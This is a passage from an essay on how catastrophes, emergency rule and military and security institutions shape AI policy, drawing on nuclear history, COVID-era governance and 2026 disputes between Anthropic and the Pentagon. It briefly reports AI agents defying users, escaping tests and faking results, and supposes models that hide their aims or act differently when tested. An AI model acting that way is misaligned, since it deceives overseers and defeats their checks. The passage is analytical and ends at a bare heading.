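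Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that people need a disaster to become careful. Amodei had already argued for slowing down that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Still, the timing makes it hard to rule out that the break-ins influenced the decision. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) noted that pressure on the industry had grown in recent months after AI models appeared to evade human instructions. An executive can truthfully say that no incident caused a decision, even if several incidents made it easier to defend.

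Many employees were worried too. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 people at leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for slowing automated AI research worldwide. They made the request because of how quickly AI might improve, and wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Like the atomic scientists, they did not need to see a disaster first to be worried.

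Anthropic also moved over 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment, while it kept selling its current models, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei considers a six-week delay a substantial sacrifice when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will barely postpone the danger. In its modelling, reported by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, six weeks without pretraining pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which the group suspected was a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of the company's research continues in the meantime.

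A second measure may achieve more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. Lifland estimated that continuing this while AI was improving rapidly would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figure is not an independent check.

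These estimates measure how long the danger is postponed, but Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. Six weeks of that work could reduce the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. Nobody outside the company can yet tell how much the work will achieve.

### Accidents that people survive

Some people who worry about AI doubt that small accidents help at all. They argue that every accident people survive is evidence that such accidents are survivable, so engineers will fix the immediate fault and feel more confident than before.

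The history of Three Mile Island supports them. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators had made the same mistake about the cooling water. Their reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that the mistake could uncover the core, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

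Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making, reproduced this kind of complacency in an experiment. Participants directing a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to keep driving when a dust storm threatened. Three-quarters of those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of those who didn't know this. In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that a near miss can have the opposite effect if people see how close it came to causing harm. For example, a hurricane that misses a house can still lead its owner to buy insurance if it drops a tree on the neighbour's car.

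By the time of the Hugging Face report, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigation is important because a company that reads such a list as 44 harmless events may relax, whereas a detailed account of what the agents attempted could make it more cautious. One of the METR investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

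A disaster that killed millions would be much harder to treat as a success. Even then, the survivors could blame somebody else's machine. Soviet officials blamed Three Mile Island on capitalist greed, and after Chernobyl Western operators pointed out, correctly, that their own reactors had a different design. If one country's AI system caused the deaths, its government might accept strict limits while its rivals concluded that their own systems were safer. The survivors would most likely adopt strict containment and monitoring, since engineers can add both without giving up the technology. A lasting agreement not to build more powerful systems would require rival governments to accept that their own systems could fail in the same way.

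## Who would govern after a catastrophe

A catastrophe can change a government's attitude to AI by changing who governs. The atomic bomb killed Hiroshima's mayor, Senkichi Awaya, but Field Marshal Shunroku Hata, who commanded the army in western Japan, was only slightly injured and took over the running of the city. In April 1947 Hiroshima held its first direct election for mayor and chose Shinzo Hamai, a civil servant who had managed the city's rations and found food for survivors in the days after the bombing. That August he read out the first of the city's annual peace declarations. Control of the city had passed from a soldier to a peace campaigner within two years, but Hamai might never have stood for election if the American occupation had not dissolved Hata's army.

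Suppose a country's AI policy depends on 80 civilian officials and 20 military officers. Of these, 48 civilians and four officers would delay a risky system, a majority of 52 out of 100. A nuclear strike then kills 60 of the civilians, whatever their opinions, and spares all the officers because they are in a bunker. If the 20 remaining civilians are typical, 12 of them favour delay, which makes 16 out of 40 with the four officers. Support for delay has dropped from 52 to 40 percent without anyone changing their mind. If the officers had been as careful as the civilians, the strike would not have changed the percentage. This selection effect depends on the difference between the groups, and whether real officers are less careful about AI is a separate question.

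### Whom the plans protect

Governments with nuclear-armed enemies have long made continuity-of-government plans, which set out who takes over if an attack kills the leaders. American plans protect the executive branch best. The law lists 18 officials who could succeed the president in turn, and one cabinet member stays away when the others gather for the State of the Union address. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush kept about 100 senior officials at a time in secret sites outside Washington. Leading members of Congress said nobody had told them about this arrangement.

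Congress would take longer to recover. In most states the governor can appoint someone to replace a dead senator, but the Constitution requires elections for the House of Representatives. A 2005 law gives the states 49 days to hold these elections if more than 100 seats are empty. A president could make many decisions about AI in that time. The journalist James Mann reported that planners in the Reagan administration, who trained teams to take over after a Soviet attack, decided it would be easier to govern without reviving Congress.

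Some plans also put new people in office. In 1958 President Eisenhower secretly chose the heads of emergency agencies that would run much of the economy after a nuclear attack. Some were serving officials, but the president of the broadcaster CBS was to run communications and the president of Owens-Corning Fiberglas was to run industrial production. A government that made such a list for computing today would probably choose executives of AI and cloud companies, because few other people know how to run large data centres.

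These plans often left out officials' families. Chief Justice Earl Warren reportedly gave back his pass for a government shelter because it did not cover his wife. Some officials would therefore survive unhurt but lose their families, which makes their attitude to risk harder to predict than that of the Turkish conscripts who returned to undamaged towns.

### When the plans fail

If the plans fail, power tends to go to whoever can still give orders that people obey. Armed forces have an advantage because they own radios, fuel and food stores, and each unit knows who takes command when its leader dies. From 1961 to 1990 the United States always had a general in the air who could direct the nuclear forces if an attack destroyed their headquarters. Health and energy ministries have nothing similar. Surviving ministers might have to ask officers to deliver food and pass on messages, and those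 officers could soon gain influence over other decisions, even without planning a coup.

Anastasio Somoza left Nicaragua's presidency in May 1972 but still commanded the National Guard. When an earthquake wrecked the capital that December, he took charge through an emergency committee. He was president again by the end of 1974.

Emergency rule also makes it easier for a government to remove people it already distrusts. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes purges of Turkey's civil service, courts and universities during the state of emergency after a failed coup in 2016. The government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree. Governments can also silence experts with milder measures. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for warning colleagues about a new illness. An engineer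 who reported that an AI system was misbehaving might be reprimanded too, and colleagues would learn to keep quiet, as some scientists did in Oppenheimer's time.

### How often emergency rule does lasting damage

COVID-19 is the best recent evidence of how often governments turn to exceptional powers. *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), an essay by Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reports that 124 countries declared a state of emergency in 2020 and that 32 used their armed forces or military rules to enforce restrictions.

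Most democracies used these powers with restraint. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish centre that measures democracy, found in *An Update on Pandemic Backsliding* (2020) that most had committed no violations of democratic standards or only minor ones. It reported worrying developments in 89 countries, but most of those were already autocratic. Restrictions on the media were the most common problem. By January 2021, the centre had recorded major violations of press freedom in 90 of 144 countries, according to the New Statesman (2021). However, *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) found that violations tended to come early and became less common over time.

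*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An increase of that size would raise a 4 percent annual chance of erosion, for example, to 7 percent. The first edition of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 percent and compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Leaders who want to weaken democracy may declare more emergencies, in which case the figures overstate the effect of the emergencies themselves.

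The Israeli study of Turkey, Hungary, India, Venezuela and South Korea shows how emergencies can speed up democratic decline, but it covers only democracies already known to have declined, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Attempts to seize power can also fail, as one did in South Korea. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law and ordered troops to seize the National Assembly. Protesters, parliamentary staff and hesitant soldiers stopped him overnight, and he later lost office.

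The kind of disaster that leads to the emergency also matters. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, and found that governments were more likely to break the rules after political turmoil than after natural disasters. A nuclear war would probably involve far more political turmoil than a pandemic.

Exceptional powers do not reliably save lives either. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, found that more people died in disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. In an earlier version of the analysis, which covered up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, the power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of the pattern, which appeared whether or not the government had declared an emergency.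 States that write such constitutions may also prepare badly for disasters. The finding is a good reason to doubt a ruler who says that safety requires unlimited power, but it doesn't prove that emergency powers caused the additional deaths.

### Why powers outlast the crisis

The economist Robert Higgs called the lasting growth of government after crises a *ratchet effect*. In an interview quoted in the Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021), he explained that government expands abruptly to meet a threat and shrinks afterwards, but not to the size it would have reached without the crisis. American Heritage's *Warfare State* describes a simpler version in American history, in which the national government shrinks after each war but never to its pre-war level.

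The Second World War only partly supports Higgs. American federal spending rose from about 10 percent of national income in 1940 to more than 40 percent in 1944, then fell to about 11 percent by 1948. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to 1.5 million, which was still more than four times their size in 1939. Employers also kept deducting income tax from wages, which Congress had first required in 1943 to help pay for the war. Higgs complained in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that economists had tested his idea on spending alone and expected it to fit every case. His complaint is fair, but a theory that allows exceptions and many measures of power is hard to prove wrong.

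Hungary is a current example of why emergency powers persist. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, reports that the government ruled almost continuously under a "state of danger" from March 2020 and issued more than a thousand emergency decrees, many of them unrelated to the emergency. Voters removed Prime Minister Viktor Orbán in April 2026, and the state of danger expired on 13 May (EconoTimes, *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms*, 2026). But the decrees would have lapsed with it, including some that protected people, such as farmers whose loan repayments the government had paused after frost and drought.

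Telex's *After six years special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) reports that Hungary's new parliament voted at its first sitting to give the emergency decrees the status of law. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary 6 year state of emergency ends* adds that most of the payment pauses now end on 30 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) reports that in September the new government also extended a separate migration emergency dating from 2016. Even reformers can find emergency measures hard to drop once people depend on them. If an AI system had been allocating food under emergency powers for three years, a new government might keep it running for the same reason, even if nobody had tested it much.

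Emergency restrictions can outlast an emergency just as emergency permissions can, so lasting emergency measures sometimes favor caution. Passengers still go through airport checks that governments introduced after the September 11 attacks. If the first government after a catastrophe banned dangerous AI training by decree, its successors might keep the ban out of habit.

### Soldiers and frightened officials

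In *The Garrison State* (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell thought that in a world of constant danger, "specialists on violence" might replace businessmen and politicians as the most powerful group. They would learn to manage factories and public opinion as well as armies, and they would have a reason to keep people frightened, because fear would justify their power.

The Cold War tested this prediction, and the United States did not become a garrison state. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) argues that Americans' distrust of central power limited taxes, conscription and government control of industry. But the United States had emerged from the Second World War with its cities intact and its economy booming. A government that had lost its capital and still faced an armed enemy would be closer to the conditions Lasswell had in mind.

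Kemp's essay is about officials more generally. His "stomp reflex" is the tendency of governments in a crisis to strengthen those at the top and restrict everyone else. Politicians often justify this by saying that the public will panic. Kemp cites the sociologist Lee Clarke, who concluded from decades of research on floods, fires and earthquakes that mass panic is rare and that people usually help one another. Clarke and Caron Chess described *elite panic*, in which leaders may overreact because they expect the public to panic, may spread fear themselves, or may lose their nerve.

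After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and deal with looters. Many of the reports of murder and violence circulating at the time turned out to be false. An official who expected this kind of disorder after a larger catastrophe might want AI for surveillance, and might hide an AI accident in case the news caused a riot.

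The research on public cooperation is a limited guide to global catastrophe because most of the disasters studied were local, and victims could expect food and rescuers from elsewhere. People who share food with their neighbours for a week might not do so through a two-year famine. Kemp has stronger evidence for his argument that repression often fails to achieve its own aims. He cites a review of 20 kinds of response to COVID-19, in which surveillance and the use of police and the army ranked among the seven least effective.

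### Buying speed for a vaccine

An emergency can also change how much risk the same officials accept. In May 2020 the United States launched Operation Warp Speed to produce COVID-19 vaccines quickly, under Moncef Slaoui, a former drug-company executive, and Gustave Perna, an army general. The government paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, accepting that it would lose the money if they failed. Companies overlapped stages of testing and built up production while trials were still running.

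The main safety checks remained. Pfizer's final trial had about 44,000 participants, roughly half of whom received a placebo. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines, wanted a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, and it published that standard despite resistance from the White House. Outside experts discussed the data in public before the agency authorised the vaccine on 11 December. Longer follow-up came only after authorisation. Even a large trial could not detect very rare harms, and later monitoring found that the vaccine occasionally caused heart inflammation, mostly in young men.

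The Russian government was also in a hurry, but it risked its citizens' health, whereas the American government mostly risked money. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after tests on 76 people and before the large trial that would show whether the vaccine protected anyone. The vaccine later performed well in that trial, but officials could not have known in August that it would.

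A government in a hurry to use AI could follow the American example. It could pay several independent teams to test a system at the same time, train staff to operate it while the tests ran, and be ready to scrap it if they went badly. That would take money, spare computing power and a regulator who could refuse permission, and a country recovering from nuclear war might have none of these. Dropping tests would then be the easiest way to save time. The comparison with vaccines is also imperfect, because an AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

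### When ordinary politics returns

Voters sometimes remove even successful emergency leaders. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, and Winston Churchill governed for the last five of those years with enormous powers. Two months after Germany surrendered, voters replaced him with Clement Attlee in a landslide. Attlee's government then chose to build the British atomic bomb, so the return of ordinary politics didn't make the government cautious about the most dangerous technology of the time.

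Governments can also call in the army without letting it rule. Japan sent about 100,000 troops to help after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and they remained under civilian command throughout. South Korea held a parliamentary election in April 2020, early in the pandemic, and turnout was the highest for such an election since 1992. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* finds that most countries that formally suspended some of their human rights treaty obligations did not use this to increase violations. The exceptions were countries where democracy was already in decline.

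Open government may also help societies recover. Existential Crunch's *Democratic Resilience*, part of a continuing review of research on collapse, reports that more participatory societies tended to recover better from catastrophes such as large volcanic eruptions, and that democracies have generally managed recent crises better than other governments. Kemp gives the example of Taiwan, where a health official noticed an early warning about COVID-19 on an online discussion board. The island had recorded only ten deaths from the virus by April 2021. Taiwan could close its borders easily, so its form of government doesn't fully explain the low death toll. Still, officials who read public complaints also have a better chance of hearing about a dangerous AI failure.

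### Nuclear war and pandemic compared

Nuclear war and pandemics would spare different institutions. In a nuclear war, missiles would hit capitals and military bases, killing legislators and civil servants along with many soldiers. Submarine crews, remote command posts and provincial governments would be more likely to survive. If communications failed, each might believe it was the highest authority left.

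A pandemic would leave parliament buildings, courts and telephone networks undamaged, so surviving politicians could meet remotely and replace those who had died. Who died would depend on the disease. COVID-19 was most dangerous to old people, including many senior politicians, while the 1918 influenza killed an unusual number of young adults. A virus like the 1918 one would kill many soldiers and engineers. AI researchers might be more likely than most people to survive either kind of pandemic because many can work from home. Ministers would first consult doctors, who are used to asking for trials before they trust a new treatment, rather than the military officers they would consult after a nuclear war.

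OscarD argues that Australia, New Zealand and southern South America would suffer least from a nuclear winter, because they are far from likely targets, have nearby oceans that moderate their climate, and grow a lot of food relative to their populations. These regions are also unusually democratic, which is a reason for optimism about who would govern after a nuclear war. He relied partly on language models for his list of regions, but he also cites a study that rated Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands as the most resilient to a sudden loss of sunlight.

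However, the surviving democracies might not control AI development. Neither New Zealand nor Argentina makes advanced AI chips or trains the world's leading models. If a few data centres in the United States or China still worked, their owners could have more influence over the future of AI than all the healthy democracies of the south. OscarD also argues that democracies would probably prevail because they support economic growth, but this applies to a recovery over generations and is less reassuring about the first decade.

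### Signs to watch for

The first weeks would look much the same almost everywhere, with troops in the streets and ministers ruling by decree. An observer would learn more from whether these emergency powers later ended. Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (2020) identifies watchdogs and *sunset provisions*, clauses that end a power on a set date, as the main protections against permanent restrictions. The Roman Republic used a similar limit when it appointed dictators, which it did 95 times over about 300 years, usually for six months at most. Kemp notes that they rarely abused the post. *Worth the Sacrifice?* (Maerz, Lührmann and colleagues, 2020) counts the absence of a time limit as a violation of democratic standards, along with abusive enforcement and excessive limits on the legislature.

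| What to watch | Return to ordinary government | Lasting emergency rule |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | They end on a fixed date unless the legislature renews them | The executive extends them itself, or they have no end date |
| Legislature | It meets, fills empty seats and rejects some decrees | It stays closed or approves everything |
| Food and communications | Civilian agencies take them back | The armed forces keep them |
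| Senior appointments | Candidates face public questions | Leaders appoint loyalists in secret |
| People who report dangers | They keep their jobs and their access to officials | They lose their clearances, jobs or freedom |
| Urgent AI projects | Governments pay for extra staff and parallel tests | Governments skip tests or let developers approve their own systems |

A government can use extraordinary powers without declaring a formal state of emergency. Britain never used its main emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act, against COVID-19 (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2020), but ministers still closed businesses and confined people to their homes under public health law. A government could likewise give an AI company sweeping exemptions through an ordinary contract.

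For AI, the last two rows of the table matter most. A general who lets independent testers stop a project may be safer than an elected prime minister who doesn't. The clearest evidence would be a case in which testers rejected a system that the leadership badly wanted, the rejection stood, and the testers survived.

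## How military and security institutions weigh AI risk

Armed forces and intelligence services guard codes, count ammunition and rehearse for accidents. If their officers ran a country after a catastrophe, they would bring these careful habits to AI. But these institutions developed the habits to deal with specific dangers other than misalignment.

A security official will readily see several familiar dangers in an advanced AI system. A spy might steal it, or a saboteur or the company that built it might tamper with it. An enemy might use a similar system to break codes or design weapons. The system might fail in battle and hit the wrong target. The enemy might also get a better one first, and an official who fears that most has a reason to move faster and take less care over the other dangers.

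Misalignment does not come from an enemy, and a misaligned system may do well in tests while hiding its aims. Officials can recognise some symptoms, since a system that deceives its operators resembles a disloyal employee and one that ignores orders resembles a faulty weapon. But guarding the building or changing the supplier will not help if every supplier's systems have the same problem.

### Hegseth's memorandum

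On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, sent his commanders a strategy for AI (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race and told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

He may have meant imperfect agreement among the department's many offices rather than AI misalignment, since he did not define the word and the sentence comes in a paragraph about learning speed and adoption rates. It would be a mistake to quote it as the Pentagon's considered view of AI systems with aims of their own.

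His other instructions are clearer. He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers" to rapid use, and he wanted them to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive requirements not set by statute. The department was to put the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release, and this would be a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. One project was to develop AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Developers test their models before release, but 30 days leaves the department little time to check how a model behaves in such dangerous uses.

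The memorandum would also affect careers. Project leaders must show progress every month, and the department's AI office ranks projects by speed and impact. Commanders whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI can expect budget reviews. Hegseth asked for measures of how quickly systems reach users and how much people use them, but not of faults found or systems withdrawn, so an officer who spent three months finding a dangerous flaw would look slow.

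Orders like these show what leaders want, but large departments often carry out orders slowly. The board still can't waive a statute, and only cleared users with a valid purpose can get the department's data. But the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review them, was a directive rather than a statute, so the board's powers seem to extend to it. Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, think the push for AI changes how the department distributes decision-making authority.

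Hegseth wrote all this before any such catastrophe. Comparing a general after a nuclear war with a peacetime regulator therefore exaggerates the war's effect, because the officials who would have been in charge without the war were already trying to act as if they were fighting one. In the United States, a catastrophe might have less effect on what defence officials want than on what still restrains them, because it could remove statutes, courts and companies that can refuse them.

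### The dispute with Anthropic

One company, Anthropic, did refuse some military uses of its AI models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

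Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, an objection of the kind soldiers normally take seriously. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it didn't, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the quarrel was mainly about who had the right to decide how Claude could be used.

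Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. This nearly describes misalignment, except that Michael attributed the hostile intention to the company rather than the model.

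On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If so, banning Claude did not reduce the danger of using black-box models. It left the Pentagon with other companies' models and fewer conditions on their use.

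A federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of a separate exclusion, which Hegseth had ordered under a different law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges held on 25 September that Hegseth had ample grounds for it. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Gregory Katsas, one of the two judges in the majority, worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao, the other, called it "a fundamental black box". That reasoning could justify caution about every advanced model, but here it helped the department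 exclude the supplier that wanted tighter limits.

The Pentagon had a serious argument that an army can't depend on a weapon whose maker might forbid its use halfway through a battle, and that voters elect governments, not software companies, to make military decisions. The California court agreed that the department could choose any supplier it liked. But if the department buys only from companies that set no conditions, the cautious ones will disappear from its list of suppliers. This would be a selection effect like the one that removed Oppenheimer, and it could happen without anyone deciding that safety was unimportant.

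War also made the judges more deferential. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict". Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will. After a nuclear war, a company in Anthropic's position might find no court willing to consider its objections.

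### When the government slowed AI down

The same administration also restricted AI systems that worried it. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most powerful models. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month after Anthropic added safeguards, the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, in Fortune). He meant that the model served his country, not that it was free of misalignment.

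The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, went further that autumn. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work.

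VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cited sources who said that all three had. Anthropic had reportedly held off since October, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was considering further rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and let the agency see any major discovery first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions.

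Security officials evidently don't always choose speed. The NSA asked leading American companies to stop their AI cryptography research, although foreign laboratories could carry on. According to 杨's (2026) Chinese account of the Reuters story, *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制*, the independent security expert Christopher Soghoian objected that nobody can monopolise a mathematical discovery. The article also cites an estimate that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. By then, Anthropic's pause had already lasted almost two months. If the estimate is accurate, the NSA was willing to give up much of the American lead to protect the country's secrets.

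However, the NSA's trade is code-breaking, so it understood better than anyone that a thief could immediately use the discovery against the United States. The proposed rules would also let the agency see discoveries while keeping them from other people, much as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made bomb research secret without ending it. An AI system with hidden aims would pose a less definite threat to everybody, and no agency has spent 70 years preparing for such a threat.

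The secrecy of these controls is another weakness. VandeHei, who thought the NSA's involvement in AI safety was sensible, reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without publicly explaining why. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the government had not published its framework. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticised the executive order on AI for relying on broad discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. A secret restriction can protect the public for a while, but officials can also drop it in secret, and they would be most tempted to do so when a rival seemed to be gaining.

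### Soldiers who hesitate

Officers are often less enthusiastic about military AI than their political leaders. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed hundreds of trainee officers in Australia and found them much less willing to serve alongside armed robots as human control over the robots decreased. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer, surveyed colleagues at two war colleges and found that they trusted AI more when it helped with limited battlefield tasks and a person supervised it. But some officers supported adopting AI systems they did not trust, which Lushenko called a trust paradox. They may have thought an untrustworthy system was better than having none when an enemy had one.

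Chinese military writers also have doubts about AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews 59 articles that Chinese defence experts published between 2017 and 2022. Many of the experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and networks that an enemy could disrupt, and some feared that AI would make a crisis harder to control. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

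These articles show that the American officers' worries are not unique to democracies, but the articles are weaker evidence of restraint. An expert who lists the obstacles to military AI may be asking for money to overcome them. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, so the doubts had not stopped the armed forces from trying to buy AI.

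The historical evidence also shows that military officers can be cautious about starting a war but aggressive once they are in it. In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), a study of American decisions about using force, Richard Betts found that military chiefs were generally no keener than civilian officials to start an intervention, and that their advice carried most weight when they opposed one. In 1954, for example, the army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, argued against fighting to rescue the French in Vietnam. But once leaders had decided to fight, officers tended to want more force and fewer restrictions. If the same pattern holds for AI, generals might resist adopting an unfamiliar system and then, once they depended on it in a war, resist limits on it.

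Military service may affect people differently if they never see combat. Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam compared the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state in office between 1875 and 2004. The leaders most likely to start wars and armed disputes were former rebels and those who had served in the armed forces without fighting. Horowitz and Stam suggest that serving without fighting makes leaders familiar with using force but doesn't teach them the harm it does. This is only weak evidence about AI, since starting a war is a different decision from approving an AI system. Still, many of the officers who might govern from command bunkers after a nuclear war could have served without seeing combat.

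### Submarine reactors and nuclear bombers

The American navy's use of nuclear reactors is the best example of military safety. Admiral Hyman Rickover started the programme in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. Under him and his successors, the navy has operated reactors at sea for thousands of reactor-years without a reactor accident that released significant radiation. Rickover interviewed the officers who would run the reactors, insisted on conservative designs and punished people who hid mistakes. He also held posts in both the navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so admirals who wanted ships quickly found it very hard to overrule him. The head of the programme now serves an eight-year term, longer than most admirals stay in a job.

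The Soviet navy faced the same rivalry and got much worse results. It rushed the submarine K-19 into service, and in July 1961 a cooling failure aboard gave eight crewmen fatal doses of radiation. In 1985 an explosion killed ten people during the refuelling of another submarine, K-431. Military competition therefore doesn't determine how safely a country handles a dangerous technology. The authority of the people responsible for safety seems to matter a lot.

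Rickover had advantages that an AI safety officer would lack. Engineers understood what could go wrong in a reactor and could place gauges to detect it. An accident in an American port might also have ended the programme, so the navy needed safe reactors to keep its submarines. But Rickover's standards had not covered the rest of the ship. In 1963 the submarine *Thresher* was lost with all 129 men aboard, probably because of flooding that did not start with a reactor fault. Two months later the navy began a strict programme to protect submarine hulls from flooding.

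The men in charge of nuclear weapons also had strong reasons to be careful, but Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) documents a long series of near-accidents. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for a person, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin triggered the wrong alarm, which ordered pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. They were heading for the runway when an officer drove out and stopped them.

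Sagan thought some safety measures created new dangers. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, in Greenland, where the United States had a radar station to detect Soviet missiles. The air force had been flying bombers there so that crews could check whether the station still existed if communications with it failed. If the plane had hit the station, or one of its bombs had exploded, commanders might have thought a Soviet attack had begun.

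He also argued that the commands were bad at learning from their mistakes. Officers had reasons to hide mistakes from their superiors, and the superiors had reasons to hide them from civilians. Investigators often blamed individuals for faults in the system. The Soviet Union treated honest mistakes no better. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false, and his superiors later reprimanded him for not filling in his log.

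No nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, so Sagan's critics can reply that the safeguards worked. He answered that luck had played a part, and the false alarm set off by a bear supports him. The navy's admirers also have a point, since the same government ran the reactor programme and the bomber force in the same years. An AI project could come to resemble either one. Secrecy would make it more likely to resemble the bomber force, especially if a government had just lost a war and wanted to hide its failures from its enemies.

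### Israeli targeting after October 2023

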